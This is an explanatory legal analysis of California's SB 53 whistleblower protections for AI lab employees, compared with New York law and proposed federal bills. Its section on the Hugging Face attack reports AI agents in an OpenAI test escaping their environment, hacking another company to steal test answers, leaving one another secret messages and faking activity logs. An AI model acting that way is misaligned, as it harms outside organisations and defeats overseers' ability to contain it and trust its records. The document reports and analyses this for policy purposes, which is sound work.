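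The act does not require the state to publish a list of these companies, and developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used. On 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. xAI became part of SpaceX in February. The act counts affiliates' revenue, and SpaceX's is far above $500 million, so xAI almost certainly now qualifies as large too.

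Anthropic, Google and Meta pass the revenue test, so their status depends on how much computing power they used to train their models. All three have probably crossed that threshold with newer models, but an outsider cannot confirm this without their figures. The San Francisco Public Press described Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had approved SB 53, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local.

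By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, considering how easily outsiders could verify which companies the definitions cover. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Ziosi (2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

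An employee may not know whether the company used enough computing power to count as a frontier developer. Section 1102.5 would probably still protect an employee who reported a violation in the reasonable but mistaken belief that the company was subject to SB 53. Reporting a danger is riskier because section 1107.1 restricts only frontier developers. If the company turned out not to be one, the employee would probably have no claim under that section.

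### Contracts that block a report

A frontier developer may not make, adopt, enforce or enter into a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Because the ban includes enforcement, a lab cannot use a 2023 confidentiality agreement to stop a protected report about a danger in 2026. It also may not enter into a new contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5.

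Covered employees also benefit because section 1107.1 has no trade-secret exemption like the one in section 1102.5, a difference critics have largely overlooked. The act directs the Attorney General to consider trade secrets before sharing covered employees' reports. That instruction would make little sense if an employee lost protection by including a trade secret. A safety evaluator can therefore attach a test file to a report with more confidence than a product engineer can.

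The evaluator would still take some risk by reporting a danger. The federal trade-secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law, so the lab might bring a federal suit over secrets in a report about a danger that involved no such violation. The evaluator could reply that SB 53 had removed any duty to keep those facts from the Attorney General and that the suit was itself retaliation, but a federal court might not agree.

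The section's ban on retaliation is badly worded. Read strictly, it forbids a "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that retaliates against an employee, but does not clearly forbid a manager from firing someone when no such rule or contract is involved. Other parts of the section refer to actions against the employee and to discipline and termination, so a court would almost certainly conclude that legislators meant to cover such firings too.

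The same wording partly answers the complaint that SB 53 does not mention equity. An equity plan that cancelled an employee's vested shares because the employee made a protected report would be a contract that retaliates, so the act would forbid it. The San Francisco Public Press seems to have misread section 1107.2 when it also suggested that the section stops whistleblowers from recovering the lost value of shares. The section uses the phrase "damage to or loss of property", which appears in the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so it limits which dangers count and does not restrict what an employee can recover for retaliation.

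SB 53 would not have prevented most of what OpenAI did in 2024. OpenAI's exit papers allowed reports to the government, so a lab that copied them today would not block reports to the Attorney General. Former employees would have to rely on the older law on silencing clauses and earned pay.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

A large frontier developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report dangers and violations anonymously. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused.

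The company needs a two-way system to send monthly updates to someone whose name it does not know, such as a mailbox that the employee opens with a code. Under the quarterly rule, an executive cannot leave the concern out of the next board meeting. The act does not define "reasonable", so the company's own lawyers could run the channel, even though they owe their duty to the company.

The company may also identify an employee who reports anonymously. If only five people knew a test result, the company may easily guess which of them reported it, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that nothing expressly forbids the company to try to identify the reporter. An employee can reduce this risk by leaving out details that only one team would know, but the company may then find the report harder to investigate.

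The institute has found that an employee may use the channel on a "good faith" belief, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly founded fear has used the channel correctly, but could still have no retaliation claim if the company learns their name and fires them.

A lower standard for the channel makes some sense, since the company should want to hear early suspicions that may prove wrong. Letting the company punish an employee for using the channel is harder to justify. The employee could argue that a process is not reasonable if it exposes people to dismissal for honest reports. A court might agree, but the act provides no specific remedy for this.

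Employees who are not covered have no guaranteed access to the company's reporting channel. If the company lets them use it, section 1102.5 should protect their reports of violations, because the people who receive those reports have the authority to investigate.

### What a court can do

The burden of proof is the same as in *Lawson*. Once a covered employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. The employee can also ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, for example to get the job back. To get the order, the employee has to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the section. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The company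 can still discipline or dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct. Section 1102.5 claims have similar rules on temporary orders.

A temporary court order can be worth a lot to an employee paid in equity. A $6 million grant over four years vests at $125,000 a month, so an order that keeps an engineer in the job during an 18-month lawsuit lets another $2.25 million vest. SB 53 does not override arbitration agreements, but OpenAI's agreement allows temporary court orders.

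The act is less clear about damages. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, but section 1107.1 does not mention back pay or other damages. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) describes a civil action for a court order, in addition to remedies under existing law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* tells employers that employees can also sue for damages. The latter reading is more plausible for a dismissed employee, who could also bring a claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy. Such a claim must be based on a statute, and SB 53 now provides one.

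Critics are right that the penalties for retaliation are small. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek, apply when large developers break the transparency rules, not when they retaliate. The Institute for Law & AI points to an older $10,000 penalty, but that belongs to section 1102.5 and may not cover a report that alleges only danger. The 90-day presumption of retaliation may not cover such a report either, because it applies to rights in the Labor Code chapter that contains section 1102.5, and SB 53 created a separate chapter. The best reply to the critics is that lost equity can make damages far larger than any of these penalties. But a company pays damages only if the employee sues and wins or settles, whereas a regulator could impose a large fine without the employee having to fund a case.

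### One misleading test report and four people who know

Suppose a San Francisco lab, which is a large frontier developer, tests a new model on 30 simulated company networks. A person chooses each target, and the model breaks into nine. The lab's staff estimate that a similar attack on a real company could cost $40 million. In its framework, the lab promises to run these tests as part of its assessment of catastrophic risk and to publish the results. But its published report states that the model broke into none.

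Nobody can make a danger report on these facts, because the expected damage from one attack is 4% of the $1 billion threshold and a person directs the model. Twenty-six such attacks would together cause more than $1 billion in damage, but they would be separate incidents.

By reporting the false result, the lab has probably made a misleading statement about its compliance with the framework and published an inaccurate summary of its assessment. It might argue that it said nothing false about catastrophic risk because a $40 million risk is not catastrophic, but that argument would not help with the separate rule on statements about the framework. If someone at the lab had copied the wrong figure by mistake, the good-faith exception might excuse the statement, but the law would still protect an employee who reasonably suspected a violation.

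| Who reports the false result | To a manager | To the Attorney General | To a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Protected by SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Protected by both; SB 53 has no trade-secret exemption | Not protected |
| Product engineer | Protected by section 1102.5 | Protected by section 1102.5, but attaching trade secrets is risky | Not protected |
| Self-employed contracted tester | Probably not protected | Probably no protection against losing the contract; immune from trade-secret claims if the report is confidential | Not protected |
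| Former employee | Doubtful | Doubtful protection against retaliation; immune from trade-secret claims if the report is confidential | No whistleblower protection, though a non-disparagement clause may be unenforceable |

The evaluator and the engineer have similar protection because both are reporting a violation. The engineer's position is weaker if the report includes the test logs, because the lab could rely on the trade-secret exemption in section 1102.5. The engineer could reduce that risk by telling the Attorney General that the published result is false and where the lab keeps the logs, without including them.

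The tester's position depends on who employs them. A freelancer probably has no retaliation claim if the lab ends the contract, though Greenberg Traurig warns developers that California's broad definitions of "employee" and joint employer could bring some contractors within the law. If the tester works for a specialist testing firm, section 1102.5 prevents that firm from punishing them for telling the Attorney General about its client's violation. But the firm knows that the section does not stop the lab from hiring another firm next time.

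The former employee can no longer be fired, but could still lose equity and perhaps a place in the next tender offer. SB 53 protects an "employee" who *is* responsible for managing certain risks, and it does not mention former employees. The former employee could argue, as under section 1102.5, that the word should include them. If, before the last day of work, the lab had a covered employee sign away the right to report, it may have broken the ban on such contracts when the employee signed.

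The former employee may be in a better position than current staff to speak to a journalist. California's rules on separation agreements protect disclosures about unlawful acts in the workplace, and do not limit who may hear them. Because SB 53 made the misleading report unlawful, the former employee could argue that a non-disparagement clause cannot stop them from calling it false. The lab would answer that a statement to the public is not an act "in the workplace". Revealing the actual score of nine out of 30 would also risk a trade secret claim.

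If the lab had published the true results, nobody in the table could rely on SB 53. The evaluator could tell the Attorney General that selling the model was reckless, but the lab could fire the evaluator for it unless another law applied. If the tests had instead shown the model attacking hospital networks on its own in a way that could kill hundreds of patients, the evaluator could make a danger report even if the lab had published everything honestly. The engineer could not make one, despite having seen the same results.

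### No protection for going public

The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. An employee who has reasonable cause to expect many deaths may tell the Attorney General, but the company could still fire them for warning the people at risk.

The best argument for this limit is that an article describing how the model broke into the nine networks could help attackers, while an official could order an investigation without revealing the method. The argument is much weaker once the employee has reported to the state and nothing has happened. SB 53 sets no deadline for the Attorney General to respond, and the only further steps it protects for an employee who receives no answer are reporting to a federal authority or to someone inside the company.

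### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mission Local, the agents got onto the internet through a software flaw and tried to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. About 700 agents joined the attack. KQED explained that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers.

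Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. That is understandable given the act's categories, since no one was reported hurt. The most relevant category was deception, because the research organisation METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But that category covers only deception that materially increases catastrophic risk, and it excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

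An OpenAI employee could reasonably have disagreed with the state, because a test designed to make a model hack is not necessarily designed to make it deceive its developer. Suppose the employee had told the Attorney General in early August that OpenAI had missed the 15-day deadline. Section 1102.5 would have protected the report if the employee had reasonable cause to think the incident qualified, even though the emergency office later decided otherwise. The employee would also have needed some evidence that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

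### What the Attorney General can do with a report

A covered employee can use the Attorney General's hotline, where officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. Employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Attorney General's annual summary may not compromise a covered employee's confidentiality. Critics worry that the state will not keep a whistleblower's identity secret, but the Institute for Law & AI's claim that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirements is too strong.

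After the initial review, the Attorney General may pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The act does not include the employee's identity among these considerations, so an employee may want to ask how the office will handle their name before giving it.

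The institute also doubts that the Attorney General can act on an employee's warning about a catastrophe. He can seek penalties if a large developer breaks the transparency rules, but SB 53 does not give him power to delay a dangerous model that is legal.

Attorney General Bonta's response to the Hugging Face attack suggests that other laws may fill some of this gap. He served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The power to demand documents makes a short tip more useful, because an employee can identify the important files and let the state obtain them. He sued in November, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

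The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, so it does not depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. Public nuisance law can cover activity that endangers a community even if no statute specifically forbids it. If the court accepts this approach, the Attorney General will be able to respond more strongly to reports of danger than SB 53 alone allows.

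But the complaint concerns an attack that had already happened. A judge would probably be more reluctant to stop a release based on one employee's prediction of a disaster, especially if the company's experts disagreed. The Attorney General would need technical evidence and staff who could explain it.

The Attorney General's office has begun to address that problem. It announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of lab employees in which every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that officials would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch's organisation, which supports whistleblowers, ran the survey before the investigation of OpenAI. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney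 General must send legislators and the Governor an annual report with anonymised information about the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed.

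## The first year under SB 53: departures, company policies and proposed repairs

Three people left OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 after disputes or protests over safety that became public, and SB 53 probably protected none of them. OpenAI dismissed an executive in January after she objected to a product launch. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, and David Robinson had left OpenAI by early October. Both publicly criticised their employers. California's whistleblower statutes protect reports to officials and to certain people inside a company, so a departing employee's public criticism is not by itself a protected disclosure.

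### An executive dismissed from OpenAI

According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed the senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues want stronger whistleblower laws, but they concede that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation.

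Even if her job made her a covered employee, SB 53 would have protected a report of danger only if it concerned a catastrophic risk. Products usually harm children one at a time, so her concerns probably fell far below that threshold.

Section 1102.5 might have helped her if she told a manager that she reasonably suspected a violation of law, such as a breach of consumer protection rules. OpenAI could have replied that an unlaunched product had not violated any law. If she argued only that a lawful launch was unwise, the section would not have applied, because it does not cover policy disagreements.

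If she made a protected report, the timing would help her, since California presumes retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of such a report. OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A discrimination complaint that a colleague filed before she raised her concerns would be much better evidence than one that surfaced afterwards. The public may never see that evidence if her contract requires arbitration.

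### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

On 8 September, Coxon announced his resignation on X after three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees replied that they agreed.

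According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that companies under pressure to race would cut corners or skip oversight steps.

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a law or describe a specific danger from one of its models. Section 1107.1, which Counsel Stack reproduces, does not list users of X among the permitted recipients. He gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving before it vested, and under *Schachter* an employee has not earned stock until they meet the conditions for it. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI threatened Daniel Kokotajlo's equity after it had already vested.

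Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, which he also criticised, and the company still controls when former employees can sell their shares. If OpenAI excluded him from a sale because of his posts, he would probably have no whistleblower claim. He would have to rely on his contract and on the company's 2024 promise to treat current and former staff alike.

The two colleagues who agreed with him could still lose their jobs. Their best protection might be sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code, which forbid employers from controlling their employees' political activities. In 1979 the California Supreme Court read "political activity" to include promoting a cause as well as supporting a candidate. An engineer who publicly calls for a law to slow AI development has a reasonable claim to that protection, and a stronger one than an engineer who says only that the company is reckless.

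Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that he had quit and called the company's culture "broken". According to the same report, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. A complaint about culture does not identify a violation, and neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects statements to the public.

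But Robinson's job put him in a good position to make a protected report. If someone with his job told the Attorney General that a published risk summary misstated a test result, section 1102.5 would protect them from dismissal. SB 53 would also protect them if their duties made them a covered employee.

### No public enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no employee was publicly known to have sued under SB 53's whistleblower sections, and the Attorney General had announced no action under them. His November suit against OpenAI relies on other laws and concerns the attack on Hugging Face, not the treatment of an employee.

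It is too early to conclude much from this. Labs may have obeyed the law, or employees may not have trusted it enough to use it. Some disputes may have settled privately or gone to arbitration. The Attorney General's first annual report, due from January 2027, should show whether covered employees are contacting his office, but it will not count concerns raised only inside their companies.

### What the companies promise

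SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel but not to publish the policy that governs it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit founded by Karl Koch, has campaigned for companies to publish their policies voluntarily. The five best-known labs differ widely in what they have made public.

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. The policy describes how staff can report suspected violations, including anonymously, and bans retaliation. The company had already removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers in May 2024.

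Anthropic made a more specific promise about criticism in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages dangerous capabilities. The company said it would not use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns, and that any non-disparagement clause it did use would let the person disclose that the clause exists. Earlier that year, it had acknowledged using non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements.

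Anthropic's promise covers criticism of lawful conduct, even though California law lets employers pay employees not to voice such criticism. But a company can revise its policy, so an employee who wants to rely on the promise should ask for it to be included in the separation agreement.

Google DeepMind and Meta rely mainly on company-wide codes of conduct, which ban retaliation against people who report suspected misconduct in good faith. Those codes are better suited to reports of fraud than to warnings that a lawful model is too dangerous to release. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI said employees could tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, which leaves out dangers that are serious but not imminent. None of these three companies appears to have matched Anthropic's public promise on non-disparagement clauses.

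A company can enforce such a clause quickly. In March 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Meta, published a memoir about the company. Within days, Meta used a non-disparagement clause in her 2017 severance agreement to obtain an emergency arbitrator's order that she stop promoting the book. The order was temporary, but it came when publicity mattered most to the book.

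### Thirty whistleblowers from other industries

With so few cases from AI labs, researchers have looked at whistleblowers elsewhere. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 people at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. For each case, the researchers used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 items, such as the person's motives and what happened to their career.

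At least 17 of the 30 suffered retaliation, and the evidence on three others was unclear, so Beri and Baker give a range of 57% to 67%. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly. Half first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually took it outside. If lab employees behave similarly, many who start with a company's internal channel will later want to report outside the company.

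Money was a motive for eight of the 30, but only four people used a legal process that could have paid them, so this does not show that rewards are ineffective. Beri and Baker therefore rely on other research, including experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing. They recommend giving AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps more than the 10% to 30% that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays.

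SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, and a share of its penalties would be small by industry standards. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, compared with the $3 million in vested equity held by the engineer in the earlier examples. Beri and Baker argue more broadly that penalties must be large enough to cancel out what a company expects to gain by breaking the law.

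Only four of the 30 sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who had both leaked government secrets, later lost it. Beri and Baker still recommend anonymous reporting. They think their sample understates the demand for it, and they are probably right, since a whistleblower who stays anonymous is less likely to appear on a list of famous ones.

They also recommend an office that advises people before they report. This would be useful in California, where an employee must have reasonable cause to believe a risk meets SB 53's definition and may have nobody independent to ask. But the evidence for the recommendation is thin. It is mainly the researchers' impression that many whistleblowers were too distressed to decide well, and an earlier study in which 13 of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems. Neither the researchers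 nor the earlier study tested whether advice leads to more or better reports.

The study provides little evidence about why some people speak up and others stay silent, because everyone in the sample spoke up and successfully drew attention to the wrongdoing. The sample is also so small that, even if its 30 members had been chosen at random from all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation would be consistent with a true rate of about 39% to 73%.

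AI labs also differ from the organisations in the sample, 43% of which were government bodies. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees, while Anthropic had roughly 5,300 when it listed its shares. Fraud and safety violations were the most common wrongdoing, so many of these whistleblowers could cite a broken rule. Few would have held millions of dollars in shares that they needed their employer's permission to sell.

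### New York's lower threshold

New York already protects many reports of danger that California leaves out. Since January 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has protected employees who report conduct by their employer that they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The section sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the employee to work on safety.

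Suppose a product engineer finds that a new model could help someone poison a small town's water supply and kill 20 people. In San Francisco, SB 53 would not protect a report of this danger, because the expected harm is too small and the engineer is probably not a covered employee. In New York, the engineer would be protected for telling a supervisor and, if the company did nothing, a public body such as Congress or one of its members, but not a newspaper.

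New York also protects former employees and individual contractors who are not themselves employers. A freelance tester in Brooklyn may therefore have a retaliation claim that one doing the same work in Oakland lacks. But New York's statute requires employees to make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, unless an exception applies, such as an imminent and serious danger. SB 53 lets a covered employee go straight to the Attorney General.

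In the debate over SB 53, industry groups argued that this kind of standard was too subjective for AI. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal employees have had similar protection for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can apply the standard, but it is less reassuring for a lab whose own experts disagree about whether a model is dangerous, since a judge would have to decide whether the employee's view was reasonable.

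### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply much of New York's approach nationwide. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) examine its text in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

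Permitted recipients would include the Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement agencies, and any member or committee of Congress. Employees could also report to a supervisor, or to a colleague they believe has the authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. They would need only a reasonable belief. As in California, they would first have to show that the report contributed to the employer's action.

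An employee who won could get the job back and recover double back pay with interest, along with compensation for other losses. Employees would have six years from the retaliation to bring a claim, or three years from discovering the important facts if that is later, up to ten years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives them 180 days. Companies could not use an advance agreement to waive these rights or force a claim into arbitration.

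Leopold Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI shows how the federal bill could help and where its drafting is weakest. California law probably did not protect his memo about the company's weak security. Under the bill, he could have described that weakness as a danger to national security. But OpenAI could have argued that it had responded appropriately, because it said it had already dealt with the incident that prompted him to share the memo with board members.

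Gitau and colleagues want to delete the words about an appropriate response for this reason. They note that the law for federal employees has no such requirement, that the bill does not define "appropriate", and that a company could cite even a cosmetic response as a defence. A company might fairly complain if an employee reported a danger that it had already fixed, but the employee would struggle to show a reasonable belief that the danger still existed.

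The federal bill covers violations of federal but not state law, so it would not protect an employee for reporting that a lab had broken SB 53, unless the report also concerned a qualifying danger. That employee could still rely on section 1102.5. The bill would help most with reports of dangers that break no law and fall below SB 53's threshold.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought in August that this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They say the amendment improves on the original bill by protecting contractors, but Gitau and colleagues found that the original already covered them.

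By early December, there was no sign that Congress had enacted either version. The original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, Grassley would have to reintroduce it.

### Clauses that deter people before they speak

The federal bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure, but it would not punish the company for writing the agreement. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this protection comes too late for a researcher who is still deciding whether to speak.

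Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt a rule for AI companies similar to the SEC's Rule 21F-17, under which an agreement can be illegal even if the company never invokes it. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. The proposed rule would cover any agreement that someone could reasonably understand to restrict protected reports.

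California is ahead of the federal bill on this point because SB 53 bans contracts that block a covered employee's protected report, even if the company never enforces them. But the ban does not clearly cover vague clauses that only discourage people from reporting, and no California agency has the SEC's record of seeking out such clauses.

### Testers whom the lab does not pay

The federal bill would protect a freelance tester whom a lab pays, but not an academic who tests a model without pay. It also might not protect an employee of an outside evaluation group, because their contract is with the group, not the lab. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

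Unpaid testers have no job at the lab to lose, but the lab can close their accounts. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to close an account. They object to a lab using those terms to remove a researcher who finds something inconvenient. A retaliation law would have to distinguish these cases, which could be difficult because security testing often involves things that ordinary users are not allowed to do.

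California is about to rely more on outside testers. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors. The state also followed Connecticut and Virginia in adopting a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and forbids registered auditors to retaliate against employees for certain whistleblowing, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This protection mostly addresses wrongdoing by auditors rather than labs. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of the 2025 version describes protection for employees who report that the auditor has broken the rules. Like section 1102.5, AB 1405 does not clearly stop a lab from dropping an auditing firm whose employee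 reports the lab.

### Equity as back pay

The federal bill would provide double back pay but does not specify whether that includes equity. Gitau and colleagues think it probably covers lost equity, but they warn that courts have often treated such losses as speculative. They also cite *Shah v. Skillz*, which held that stock options are not wages.

If a lab fired the engineer with a $200,000 salary and a $6 million equity grant over four years, and a court ordered reinstatement 18 months later, the engineer would have lost $300,000 in salary and $2.25 million in equity that would have vested, for a total of $2.55 million. The doubled award would be $600,000 if back pay covers only salary and $5.1 million if it also includes equity.

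Gitau and colleagues note that $600,000 would be a negligible sum for a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock pay, equal to 0.01% of that spending. They propose adding "equity or equity-like compensation" to the definition of back pay, while Sayidali and colleagues suggest a sentence that would make clawing back equity unlawful retaliation.

Both changes would be useful, but neither deals expressly with tender offers. A lab could leave a whistleblower's shares untouched but not invite that person to sell them. The bill's general ban on discriminating "in any other manner" might cover this, especially since the bill protects former employees. Congress could settle the question by naming exclusion from a share sale as a form of retaliation, and California could make the same change to SB 53.

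### Other repairs, including protection for going public

Gitau and colleagues also recommend fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the fine could be $50 million, or 5,000 times California's $10,000 penalty under section 1102.5. They want Congress to copy California's 90-day presumption and its temporary court orders, which can keep an employee in the job during a lawsuit.

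The immigration proposal addresses a pressure that neither SB 53 nor the federal bill mentions. Many lab employees are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so dismissal could also end their right to stay. Under the proposal, an employee who showed credible evidence of retaliation could receive permission to remain and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. Only Congress could create this protection, since states do not control immigration.

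The most controversial recommendation is to protect some disclosures to the public. Employees could go public after official or internal reports had failed, or if they reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious. They could also do so if they reasonably believed that other channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or concealment. They still could not disclose classified information.

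The proposal is more precise than the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which did not explain who decides whether a reporting process has failed. But its exception for futility is still very broad, because many lab employees already doubt that officials would understand or act on their concerns, and a court might find that doubt reasonable. Congress could narrow the exception by requiring employees to try an official channel first unless waiting would put lives at risk.

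Even this proposal would probably not have covered Coxon's posts. He did not say he had tried another channel, and a danger that may arrive by the end of the decade is hard to call imminent.

### Changes proposed for SB 53

On 21 August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first major lab to request changes to the law. The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. Its stated aim was to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry" (Fortune, 2026).

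On 9 September, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's wider position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He called for developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose protected systems their models had entered without permission. He also endorsed four California bills, including AB 1405, but proposed no change to SB 53's whistleblower protections.

OpenAI's amendments could still help whistleblowers by creating duties whose breach they could report under section 1102.5. If SB 53 required labs to monitor models during testing, an engineer who saw a lab switch off the monitoring could report it, even if nobody had been hurt. The engineer would not have to be a covered employee or estimate how many people might die. But the amendments would not help outside testers, or people who report a danger that breaks no rule.

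Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed a broader bill, AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December, the first day of California's new legislative session. It would strengthen protections for AI whistleblowers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). It would also require developers to address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it, and the state would assign independent evaluators to large developers.

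AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, which SB 53 does not allow. Employees might be more willing to risk reporting if an official could act on what they said. AB 1 would also involve more outside evaluators in the labs' testing, so legislators will have to decide whether the bill's stronger protections cover those evaluators.

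SB 27, a companion bill from State Senator Josh Becker, would require developers to report each month how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and serving customers. A false figure in one of those reports would be another violation that any employee could report. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who would receive many of the resulting complaints, is sponsoring both bills.

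### Whether Congress will override California

Congress could undo some of these protections by overriding state AI law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remained in force.

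The more serious threat to California's law is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft. Newsweek reports that for three years after enactment, it would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. The draft contains its own whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues praise, though with more reservations than they have about Grassley's bill.

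If the draft became law, labs would probably argue that it overrides SB 53's whistleblower sections, because those sections apply only to frontier developers. Employees could reply that a ban on retaliation regulates employment, not model development.

Section 1102.5 should survive federal preemption because it applies to employers in every industry, but it could become much less useful to lab employees. It protects reports of violations, and if Congress overrode the duty of labs to follow their own safety frameworks, a lab that ignored its framework would no longer violate California law. An engineer who reported the lapse would again have to point to a breach of general law, such as false advertising or deceiving investors. Congress could avoid this by stating in the preempting act that state whistleblower protections are unaffected and by writing equivalent safety duties into federal law.

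The industry has been inconsistent about what regulation it wants. Lehane wrote in September that Congress should adopt mandatory national safety rules and that states should keep legislating until it does. Later that month, executives from leading AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to WilmerHale. If Congress overrode state law and left companies to regulate themselves, companies would have fewer legal duties that employees could cite when reporting a danger.
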